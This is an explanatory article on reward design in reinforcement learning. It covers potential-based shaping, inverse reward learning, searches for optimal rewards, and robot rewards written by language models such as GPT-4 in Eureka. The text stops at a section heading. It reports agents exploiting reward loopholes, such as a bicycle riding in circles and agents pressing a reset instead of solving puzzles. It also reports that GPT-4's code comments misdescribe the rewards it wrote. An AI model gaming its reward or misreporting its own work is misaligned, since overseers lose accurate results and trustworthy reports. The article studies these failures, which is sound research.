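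Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to ride to the goal, and they rewarded it for moving towards the goal, even over ground it had already covered. The rule sounds like common sense, and they evidently did not foresee that the bicycle would ride in circles. Adding up the reward over one closed lap would have shown that the total was positive.

Klassen illustrates the mistake with a row of positions where each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100 and γ is 1. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and enough repetitions will earn more than any reward for reaching the goal. Using a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal fixes this. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

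Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, deliberately repeated the mistake with a modern training algorithm. Their agent had to cross a small grid to the opposite corner through the only gap in a wall or a line of lava. In 20 training runs, it got a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell and no penalty when the distance grew. None of the agents learned the task, and almost every test ended in a loop. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 points, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. When they turned the same distance measure into a potential, agents in the wall version reached the goal in 97% of the final tests.

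### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers also try to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it might be maximising, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field originally aimed to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would make it behave well at a particular task. Driving is a typical example, because it is easier to find a good driver than to write a reward function for good driving.

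An observer who sees an agent go from room A to room B to the goal can't tell whether it learned from the original reward or from the one with the fine. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that a large set of rewards will fit any observed behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then has a return of zero, so the one the observer saw is as good as any other.

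Requiring the observed policy to be the only best one excludes a reward of zero, but not rewards very close to it, since dividing the original rewards by a million still leaves advancing as the only best choice. Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that Ng and Russell instead looked for the reward under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest total margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Their rewards depended only on the state, but if an observer applied the same rule to the moves in the two rooms, the margins would be 0.4 at A and 0.19 at B with or without the fine. The penalty would then favour the original reward because its numbers are smaller, not because of anything in the agent's behaviour.

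In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards different kinds of data can tell apart, given unlimited data. A perfect agent reveals the least, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, if it makes larger mistakes less often than smaller ones. In one standard model, the odds of choosing the better of two actions are e^(βd) to 1, where d is the difference in value and β measures how reliable the agent is. If β is 1 and d is 0.4, the agent in room A advances about 60% of the time. Under a reward of zero it would advance half the time, so an observer who knows β can rule that reward out.

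The observer still can't rule out the fine, which predicts the same 60%. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of data can't rule out any potential function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a closely related result and adds that no amount of such data would help.

Asking people to compare behaviours can distinguish the two rewards, depending on what they compare. If they see only complete runs that start in A, each run has the same return under both rewards, so both predict the same answers. If they also compare fragments, they might have to choose between a single step from A to B and no step at all. Under the original reward, both options are worth 0, and people should split evenly. With the fine, the step is worth −9, and almost everyone should prefer no step. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every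 possible move. The result requires unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom fit such models.

Changing γ also separates the rewards, because the extra terms cancel only if the agent discounts at the rate the designer used to calculate them. At a γ of 0.8, the original reward still favours advancing, by 0.8 to 0.5. Under the reward with the fine, advancing is worth −9 + 0.8 × 11 = −0.2, so the agent quits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that, for agents that choose with some randomness, observers can recover the reward up to a constant if they see behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

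An observer who has seen only one environment may infer a reward that makes no sense in another. Suppose an action has two outcomes that are equally likely in a simulator. One reward gives 0 for each outcome, while another gives 100 for the first and −100 for the second. Both average 0, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the first outcome happens 90% of the time in the real world, the second reward averages 80, and an agent trained on it may seek out an action that has no value. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average value we choose for actions whose outcomes have different odds in the new environment, some reward gives them that value there and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

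This also limits what anyone can say about a system's learned objective. Several goals, some sensible and some not, may explain its behaviour equally well, and they may lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has observed.

### What the table leaves out

The −9 for advancing shows how little you can tell about the best policy from the reward for each move alone. As with the vacuum's penalty for opening its bin, the best policy also depends on the surroundings and on γ. A reader can work it out in a minute for two rooms, but doing so for a large environment means solving the task, which is usually what the designers wanted the agent to do.

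A reader who has worked out the best policy still won't know how quickly an agent will find it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that for programs that learn by correcting their predictions of future reward, adding a potential to the reward has the same effect on the corrections as adding it to the starting predictions. Setting Φ(B) to −10 is therefore like lowering the agent's starting prediction for every action in B by 10 points. After one try at advancing, such an agent may well quit for 0.5, and it will go on quitting until it has explored enough to learn that the 11 points at the goal follow the fine. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

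The ideal potential is the best return the agent can get from each state, which is 0.9 in A and 1 in B. The reward for advancing is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 1 = 0. Quitting gives −0.4 and going back gives −0.19. This reward is very easy to learn from, because the penalty for each wrong move equals the return it loses and the agent never has to look more than one step ahead. It looks as useless as a reward of zero because no move in the table has a positive reward. However, the designer would have to know the ideal potential already. In practice designers estimate it, often from the distance to the goal, and Ng and colleagues found that such estimates could cut learning time substantially.

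The choice of estimate matters. In the lava version of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch of the grid reached the goal in 93% of final tests when the potential was based on the shortest open path. They reached it in 61% when the potential was based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, and in 76% with no shaping. There was no reliable difference in learning speed between agents with the straight-line potential and agents without shaping. But those with the straight-line potential died more often early on, in 53% of training episodes over the first 500,000 steps, compared with 23% without shaping.

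This is because the condition on end states requires lava, which ends the task, to have a potential of 0, while every ordinary square has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about 0.5 extra points, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding earn the same total extra reward, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has barely begun to learn still gets the 0.5 points for stepping into it.

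A well-informed potential can also fail. In the wall version, with a 5 × 5 view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus this potential gives at each step, even for standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

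Designers also choose rewards for how quickly they teach, without keeping to the potential form, and so lose its guarantee. Examples include rewarding a simulated forager for opening boxes and using language models to write rewards for robots. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile for an agent to delay finishing the task.

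## A simulated forager rewarded for opening boxes

A potential can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This guarantee is of little use to an agent that lacks the time or foresight to find the best policy. Such an agent may do better under a reward whose best policy is wrong for the task, as long as what it learns along the way is useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated choosing such a reward as a search problem, and later extended this work with Jonathan Sorg.

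### The optimal reward problem

The designer's fitness function, F, scores an agent's whole life. The name comes from evolution, which plays the designer's part for animals. The optimal reward is

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

To test a candidate reward r, the designer draws an environment M from a range of environments P and lets the agent A live there, learning only from r. The history h records everything that happens, and F(h) is the fitness of that life, which the agent never learns from. The designer averages the fitness over many lives and picks the reward with the highest average from the set of candidates, R.

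Suppose F counts meals. One candidate in R gives a point per meal, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that. It can do better because the agent is limited. Singh and colleagues accept that a point per meal would eventually produce the policy that yields the most meals, given enough time, an unchanging world and a learning method guaranteed to find it. But meals missed while the agent is learning also lower F, and in a short life these can matter more than how well it ends up eating. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as finding a new problem that is easier to solve than the original and has a closely related solution.

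### What the best reward paid for

In the main experiment, a simulated forager lived in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners and stayed there for the forager's whole life. The forager could move, open a box or eat. When it opened a closed box, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escaped, so the forager had to eat on the next step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, and once closed, it held food again. A meal satisfied the forager for one step and raised its fitness by one.

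The forager used Q-learning, which predicts the return for each action in each situation and corrects those predictions with experience. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions and reported average fitness over 200 sampled environments. The rewards could depend on the forager's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location, so it had to learn the route for itself. In one condition, it lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

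The table compares the best reward in each condition with the best "eating-only" reward, which distinguishes only between having just eaten and being hungry.

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating-only | Late food: best | Late food: eating-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
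| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is available throughout, the best reward function gives 0.7 for a meal if both boxes are open and 0.3 if only the box that held it is. A hungry forager loses 0.05 per step when only one box is open but 0.01 when both are, which gives it a reason to open the closed one. When it does, it gets 0.2, or 0.1 if the other box has closed in the meantime. Opening the box adds nothing to fitness, because the forager hasn't eaten yet. The penalty of 0.02 for two closed boxes is harder to explain, since it is smaller than the penalty for one. Singh and colleagues tried only selected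 values and don't claim to have found the optimum.

If the other box stays open, the forager should eat, because on the next step it gets 0.7 for eating and −0.01 for doing anything else. This is true even though the 0.2 reward seems to favour opening boxes and ignoring the food.

When food comes late, the best reward is negative for everything except eating. A hungry forager gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Because the forager can't end its task early, adding 0.05 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The rewards become 0.04 for opening a box, 0 for any other hungry step, and 0.55 or 0.35 for a meal. The forager therefore spends the first half of its life learning to reach and open empty boxes. When the food appeared, foragers with this reward began eating at a nearly constant rate, while those rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes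 leads to food.

A potential would have been a risky substitute, because it only shifts the agent's starting predictions, and the agent might have corrected those during 10,000 steps without food, before they became useful.

The negative numbers also help the forager explore. Its predictions start close to 0, so whatever it tries while hungry turns out worse than predicted, and actions it has not tried look better. Eating-only rewards that gave 0 for being hungry did much worse, presumably because they lacked this effect.

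Foragers with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Those with the eating-only reward mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close so that they could open it again. To make running worthwhile, Singh and colleagues had set open boxes to close after ten steps on average, which was longer than the trip to the other box. Foragers with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

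The designers wanted the forager to eat, and it ate more when it was rewarded for both eating and opening boxes than when it was rewarded only for eating. Someone who knew how quickly the food escaped could have worked out what the 0.2 was for, but from the table alone they might have concluded that the designers cared about boxes.

In a second task in the 2009 paper, food is in one corner and water in another, the forager can't eat while thirsty, and fitness counts only eating. The best of 3,240 reward functions was even odder here. It gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, as if thirst were a good thing. The forager was rarely fed, though, so it mostly received the other two rewards, −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. It learned to drink from the 0.04 difference between them. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties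 worked better than a reward that ignored thirst, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the forager didn't eat often enough.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea that a strange reward helps by compensating for a weakness in the agent. Their forager planned a fixed number of steps ahead as it searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time it ate the worm, the worm reappeared at the end of a different corridor. Besides a reward for eating, the forager could get one for taking an action it had not taken recently in the same situation.

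A forager that looked 0 steps ahead acted at random under any reward. One that looked 8 or more steps ahead could always plan a route to the worm, and no reward worked better than the one for eating. At depths in between, the reward for trying neglected actions helped, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead.

In another version, the forager could plan without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and did not remember which corridors it had checked. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate fewer than one worm per 10,000 steps. A forager acting at random ate about 60. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.989 on neglected actions and 0.147 on eating, the forager ate about 745. An agent that kept track of where the worm could be ate about 1,150. The odd reward made up for much of the forager's limitations, and a forager without them would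 not have needed it.

A reward may also stop working when the agent changes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) returned to the task with food and water and ranked 5,196 rewards by how much the agent ate while learning. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Each score averaged only ten runs, so noise may account for some of the disagreement. But one reward, which gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else, was tested in 1,000 more trials and did well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99.

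People who write rewards by hand have the same problem. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms.

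### Testing a searched reward somewhere else

A reward chosen for one environment can still work in another. Sorg and colleagues searched for rewards in two small worlds that their forager's model of its surroundings could not represent correctly. One had a dark room where the forager could not tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. Both rewards penalised going where the forager's predictions kept failing, and each worked nearly as well in the other world. But in both worlds the forager needed to make the same detour around the troublesome spot.

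Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, set a harder test and published the predictions and statistical tests before the search began. The agents had to solve grid puzzles with keys and locked doors. Each candidate reward had four "needs", which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or opening a box. The total drive was

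V = Σ wₖhₖ²

where hₖ is the level of each need, starting at 0.5, and wₖ is its weight. At each step, the agent received the fall in V, in addition to the puzzle's own reward for success. The search could vary each need's weight, how far an event relieved it and how quickly it grew back.

An adaptive search and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two puzzles. The adaptive search concentrated on regions where earlier candidates had done well. Metoyer scored each run by its average success rate during training, from 0 to 1. The adaptive search's best candidate scored 0.707 during the search but only 0.587 in fresh runs. All three of the adaptive search's finalists scored lower in fresh runs, perhaps because the search had picked candidates that were lucky as well as good. The random search's three finalists scored higher in fresh runs, which luck in selection would not explain.

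The reward that Metoyer chose from the adaptive search gave the agent about 0.24 for the first time it dropped something, 0.16 for the first pickup and 0.10 for the first door or box. The results don't show that dropping things deserved the largest reward. Among the randomly drawn candidates, those with a positive weight on dropping did worse on average. The best candidate from the random search slightly penalised dropping and did about as well as Metoyer's choice on the two training puzzles.

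Metoyer then trained agents on a third puzzle, which had played no part in the search. A run counted as solving the puzzle if it ended training with a success rate of at least 90%. With the searched reward, 4 of 20 runs solved it and the average score was 0.457. With the puzzle's own reward alone, none did and the average was 0.004. The searched reward therefore helped on a new task, but all 20 runs solved the puzzle with an older, hand-designed reward. Like the searched reward, the older one rewarded new views, but the only pickup it counted was the key and the only door it counted was the locked one. The new puzzle had several doors, and agents may have earned the searched reward's single door bonus at the wrong one, though Metoyer did not test this explanation. Counting only the events that mattered was probably a large part of the older reward's advantage, because on one of the puzzles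 used in the search, where it had to use general events, it scored only 0.073 against 0.349 for the searched reward.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of two-level search to language-model agents in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*. They trained one model to propose reward formulas that combine simple scores, such as whether the agent finished the task and how good its early steps were. On two kinds of household task not included in training, agents trained with the reward this model found succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 30% for agents rewarded only for finishing.

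In Metoyer's last test, the agent could take a new action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. On a puzzle from the original search, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs solved it, down from all 20. Agents without a reward found by search had scored 0.286 on that puzzle, though in a separate set of runs.

The reward did not make giving up on the puzzle worthwhile. The agent's extra reward is only the fall in V, so the extra rewards largely cancel, as they do with a potential, and can't total more than the starting drive of 0.64 in one attempt. The agent can collect all 0.64 by pressing the reset immediately, then solve the puzzle for nearly 1 point more. Metoyer (2026) had found the same pattern with a hand-designed reward in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Adding a reset there cut successful runs from 71 to 2 out of 80, although the best policies still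 solved the puzzle.

Near the end of training, the agents pressed the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. They had failed to learn much. A likely reason is that three of the four needs never grew back, so a single early press removed the rewards that would have led the agent to the key and the door.

Metoyer predicted the collapse before running the test, because the reward's positive weights meant that a reset would be rewarded. A person who knew about the reset could therefore have predicted the problem, but the search had no way to detect it, because none of its candidates had been trained with a reset. In Metoyer's words, "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains." A search also can't correct for faults in its own score. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), reward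 code that language models wrote for simulated robots sometimes scored highly by producing unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

A reward's success in a search is therefore evidence of how well it works with the agent, tasks and actions in that search, and weaker evidence of how well it works elsewhere. A designer can include a shortcut in the search or penalise it, but only if they anticipate it. When the hand-designed reward included a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs solved the puzzle again, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 did.

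## Robot rewards written by a language model

The searches for forager rewards adjusted numbers in a formula whose form a person had fixed in advance. A language model can write the whole formula as computer code, using any quantities the simulator tracks. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots this way. Their system, Eureka, addresses the optimal reward problem, with people supplying the fitness function and GPT-4 supplying the candidate rewards.

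### How Eureka works

For each task, Eureka goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe.
2. It writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of the code crashes, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each working reward trains a robot, and the fitness function scores the result.
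4. GPT-4 reads the best reward again, with a record of how its separate terms and the fitness changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Each search tries up to 80 rewards over five rounds of 16, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. Revising the rewards helped, since two rounds of 16 beat 32 first attempts. Showing GPT-4 the record of separate terms also helped. When it saw only the fitness, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

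The tests covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and pairs of hands. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and report that Eureka's did better on 83% of tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because they also say that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The training settings suited the human rewards, which otherwise put Eureka at a disadvantage.

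To check whether GPT-4 was only rewriting familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues scored each step of a training run with both the human reward and Eureka's, then calculated the correlation between the scores. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suspect that human rewards are further from the best possible on hard tasks, which leaves more room for Eureka's to differ. In a few cases the correlation was negative, meaning that one score tended to be high when the other was low, and the robot still did much better with Eureka's reward than with the human one. Ma and colleagues published the code of two such rewards.

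### A hand reward that looks like a mistake

In the first case, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. It gets a new target after each success, and the fitness function counts consecutive successes. Eureka's reward had a correlation of −0.26 with the human one and a "human normalised score" of 1.45. On this scale, training directly on the fitness function scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1, so Eureka's gain over direct training was 45% larger than the human reward's.

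The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. To compare two orientations, a program can multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, which gives their dot product, d. This equals the cosine of half the angle between them, so d is 1 when the object matches the target and 0 when it is half a turn away. Reversing the sign of all four numbers leaves the orientation unchanged, so d = −1 is also a perfect match. A sensible reward would therefore be highest at 1 and −1 and lowest at 0. GPT-4 wrote this instead:

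exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d))

| d | Angle from the target | min(d, 1 − d) | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 1.65 |

The reward is 1.00 when the object is as far as possible from the target, and also when it matches the target at d = 1. The reward is 1.65 when the object matches the target at d = −1, although the two matches are physically identical. According to GPT-4's comment in the code, the "min" keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but the result can range from −1 to 0.5.

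The rest of the formula is odd too. It multiplies the rotation term by a fingertip term, then subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is 0.1 or more from the object's centre. Within that distance, the fingertip term rises as the fingers get closer. If a fingertip is further away, the code sets its distance to zero, which gives it the highest possible value. With the object at d = −1, the reward is 0.67 if all five fingertips are 0.09 away and 1.15 if they are all more than 0.1 away.

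Ma and colleagues don't explain why this reward works. It may work because the rotation term is highest at a correct orientation and rises all the way from d = 0.5 to d = −1, so a hand that kept turning the object in that direction would reach the target.

Even so, the best policy under this reward is probably not the one the designers wanted. The code gives no bonus for reaching the target, and reaching it brings a new target, which will usually lower the rotation term. A perfect maximiser would probably hold the object just short of the target for as long as it could. The trained hand did well on the fitness function, so it can't have spent most of its time doing this. Like some of the forager's rewards, this one may have been useful only because the learner didn't find the best policy.

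A reader familiar with quaternions would probably have rejected the reward, while another reader might have seen nothing wrong with it. Eureka never checks whether a reward makes sense, and keeps whichever one scores best.

GPT-4's explanations are also unreliable. In another search on the same task, it added a term it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. At speeds above 5, the code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the penalty almost disappears for the fastest spins. The fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the change may have made no difference.

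### A cabinet reward that reads as sensible

In the second case, a robot arm has to open a cabinet drawer. The reward adds three terms:

1/(1 + 20g) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x)

Here g is the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms can't exceed 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 when x is 0.1, and about 2,440 when x is 0.39, where the fitness function counts the drawer as open. Anyone who can read the formula can see that it rewards the robot for moving to the handle, closing its fingers on it and, above all, pulling the drawer open.

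Yet this reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the human one, slightly more negative than the hand's. A negative correlation therefore doesn't make a reward unintelligible. The correlation also depends on which steps the calculation includes and on the shape of the formulas. If a term grows from 1 to more than 2,000, a few steps with an open drawer have most of the influence on the result.

The normalised score for this reward was 11.98. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports raw success rates from its own tests of 11% for the human reward and 4% for training directly on the fitness function. The normalised score takes a reward's gain over the fitness-function result and divides it by the difference between these two baselines, which is only 7 percentage points. With those baselines, a success rate of 88%, eight times that of the human reward, would give a score of 12.

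Eureka has also been much less successful on this task when other researchers have tested it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it reached 52% with GPT-4o and 1% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran it ten times in a newer simulator with another small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The best reward it found kept the drawer open 26% of the time, compared with 36% for the simulator's own reward, though both figures varied widely between training runs. They blame a gap between the task and the simulator code the model worked from.

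### Newer searches

Eureka used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and researchers have since changed both the models and the search. Rewards written in a single attempt are still unreliable. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in grid puzzles. In a puzzle with lava, agents succeeded 38% of the time with a reward written in one attempt, compared with 64% with no added reward. In a puzzle with a key and a door, they succeeded 98% of the time with a reward revised after short training runs, compared with 2% with no added reward. One common fault was a bonus that an agent could keep collecting, like the one that kept the bicycle circling.

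Gao and colleagues improved the search with RF-Agent, which keeps every earlier attempt in a tree, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward from the previous round. RF-Agent can return to an abandoned idea or combine parts of several rewards. On seven tasks with GPT-4o, its average normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. The drawer task accounts for more than half of RF-Agent's total and just under half of Eureka's, because scores on that task are divided by a small number. Without it, the averages fall to about 1.34 and 1.19, but RF-Agent still leads and both systems still beat the human rewards.

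Like Eureka, RF-Agent used the benchmark's fitness function as a guide. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to work without one. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a description of the robot and the task, decides how to measure success and writes code for the measurement. The system then uses a vote across three such measures to choose which reward to keep. On five tasks, new robots trained with the average LEARN-Opt reward did worse than those trained with the simulator's own reward. The best of ten LEARN-Opt rewards did better than the simulator's on four of the five tasks, though often by less than the margin of error. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave the system their own measures of success, the average speed of a four-legged robot rose from 5.3 to 7.0, about the same as with the simulator's reward.

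Choosing the best of ten also required a score from outside the system. LEARN-Opt picked the winner of each search using measures it had invented, but Cardenoso and Caarls compared the ten winners using their own measures. Someone without such a measure would not know which winner to use.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much a person's comments help. They asked for an agent that would win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and GPT-4.1 used video and driving data to pick the best of the trained agents. One of the researchers then described what was wrong with that agent, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round. In another version, a language model wrote the comments instead.

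They ran each version ten times and compared the final agents with GT Sophy, a racing agent from Sony that has beaten top human players. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period.

| Version of the search | Agents within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
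| Ten rewards per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Without human comments, the search could still produce a very fast driver, but most of its agents hit other cars or left the track too much. The language model's comments seem to have lacked a person's sense of what to fix next. GPT-4.1's choices were probably not the main problem, because it also picked the agents in the version where all ten stayed within the limits. It agreed with human judges on 74% of comparisons, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (79%).

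The racing study also compared the generated rewards with GT Sophy's human-written one. A reward's similarity to GT Sophy's correlated only weakly with how well its agent raced (−0.18). Adjusting the weights on the terms brought many of the rewards closer to GT Sophy's, so part of the difference was in the weights. This fits the Eureka experiments, in which GPT-4 could greatly improve poor human rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. In a task where two hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, GPT-4 kept the distances used in the human reward but changed their scales and weights, and success rose from 11% to 91%.

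### The score that people chose

All of these results depend on someone's decision about what to count. In Eureka, that decision can override the instructions. The benchmark describes the task "DoorOpenInward" as closing an open door, but the task's fitness function counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which appears to mean that the door is open. GPT-4 is given the description, yet the search keeps whichever reward gets the higher fitness.

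A score can also leave out part of what people want. Eureka's fitness function for a running humanoid measures only forward progress. Ma and colleagues tried replacing it with comments from a person who watched the robot. GPT-4's first reward was for forward speed, with penalties for wasted energy, strained joints and falling. The robot moved in squat jumps. GPT-4 then added a term for alternating the legs, and the robot waddled like a duck with its body close to the ground. After GPT-4 added a penalty for a low body, the robot hopped on one foot.

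The code allowed the hopping because the term for alternating legs depended on the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, which a robot can maintain without alternating its legs. GPT-4's next revision dropped the penalty for a low body, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it. When 20 people compared the final robot with the best runner from the ordinary search, a large majority preferred the final robot, although it was slower.

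This problem persists with newer models. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks that specify how a robot should move. They warn that a four-legged robot rewarded for trotting might pull itself along with its front legs, drag the hind ones and still earn a high reward for moving forward. In their tests, Eureka's robots scored about 80% on trotting but only 1% on cantering, 2% on crawling sideways like a crab and 1% on creeping like a spider.

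The paper's own system, ROOT, uses a second model to describe, from videos, how each trained robot's movement differs from the request. ROOT scored 71% on cantering, 48% on crab-crawling and 36% on spider-creeping, though another system did better on each of the last two. When people compared videos, they preferred ROOT's robots to those of other systems 51% to 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than some of the scores suggest.

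ROOT's percentages also come from formulas, which check things like whether the feet touch the ground in the right pattern. In the racing study, Ma and colleagues trained GT Sophy five times and used the worst figures for collisions and for leaving the track as the limits, so all five GT Sophy agents passed by definition. A stricter limit could have disqualified some of the generated agents, and a limit on another kind of bad driving might have changed which reward looked best.

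## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Eureka's odd reward for the robot hand still depended on what the hand was doing. In 2025, researchers found that a language model could get much better at a mathematics test when its rewards were purely random.

### How marks become training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. The program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

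A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's mark with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the mark for answer i, Aᵢ is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the group's marks. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

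Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The marks are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. If all four marks are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Now suppose we assign the marks by tossing a coin and get 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1, regardless of what the answers contain. The tosses were equally likely to give 0, 1, 0, 1, which would reverse every advantage. Since every set of tosses has an equally likely opposite, each answer's advantage is zero on average.

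The model should drift at random even if most of its answers are right. When three out of four are right, the coin tends to reward more right answers than wrong ones, but it also tends to penalise more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a more general rule, in which the speed of learning is proportional to 1 minus the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. For a fair coin, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

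### What happened to Qwen

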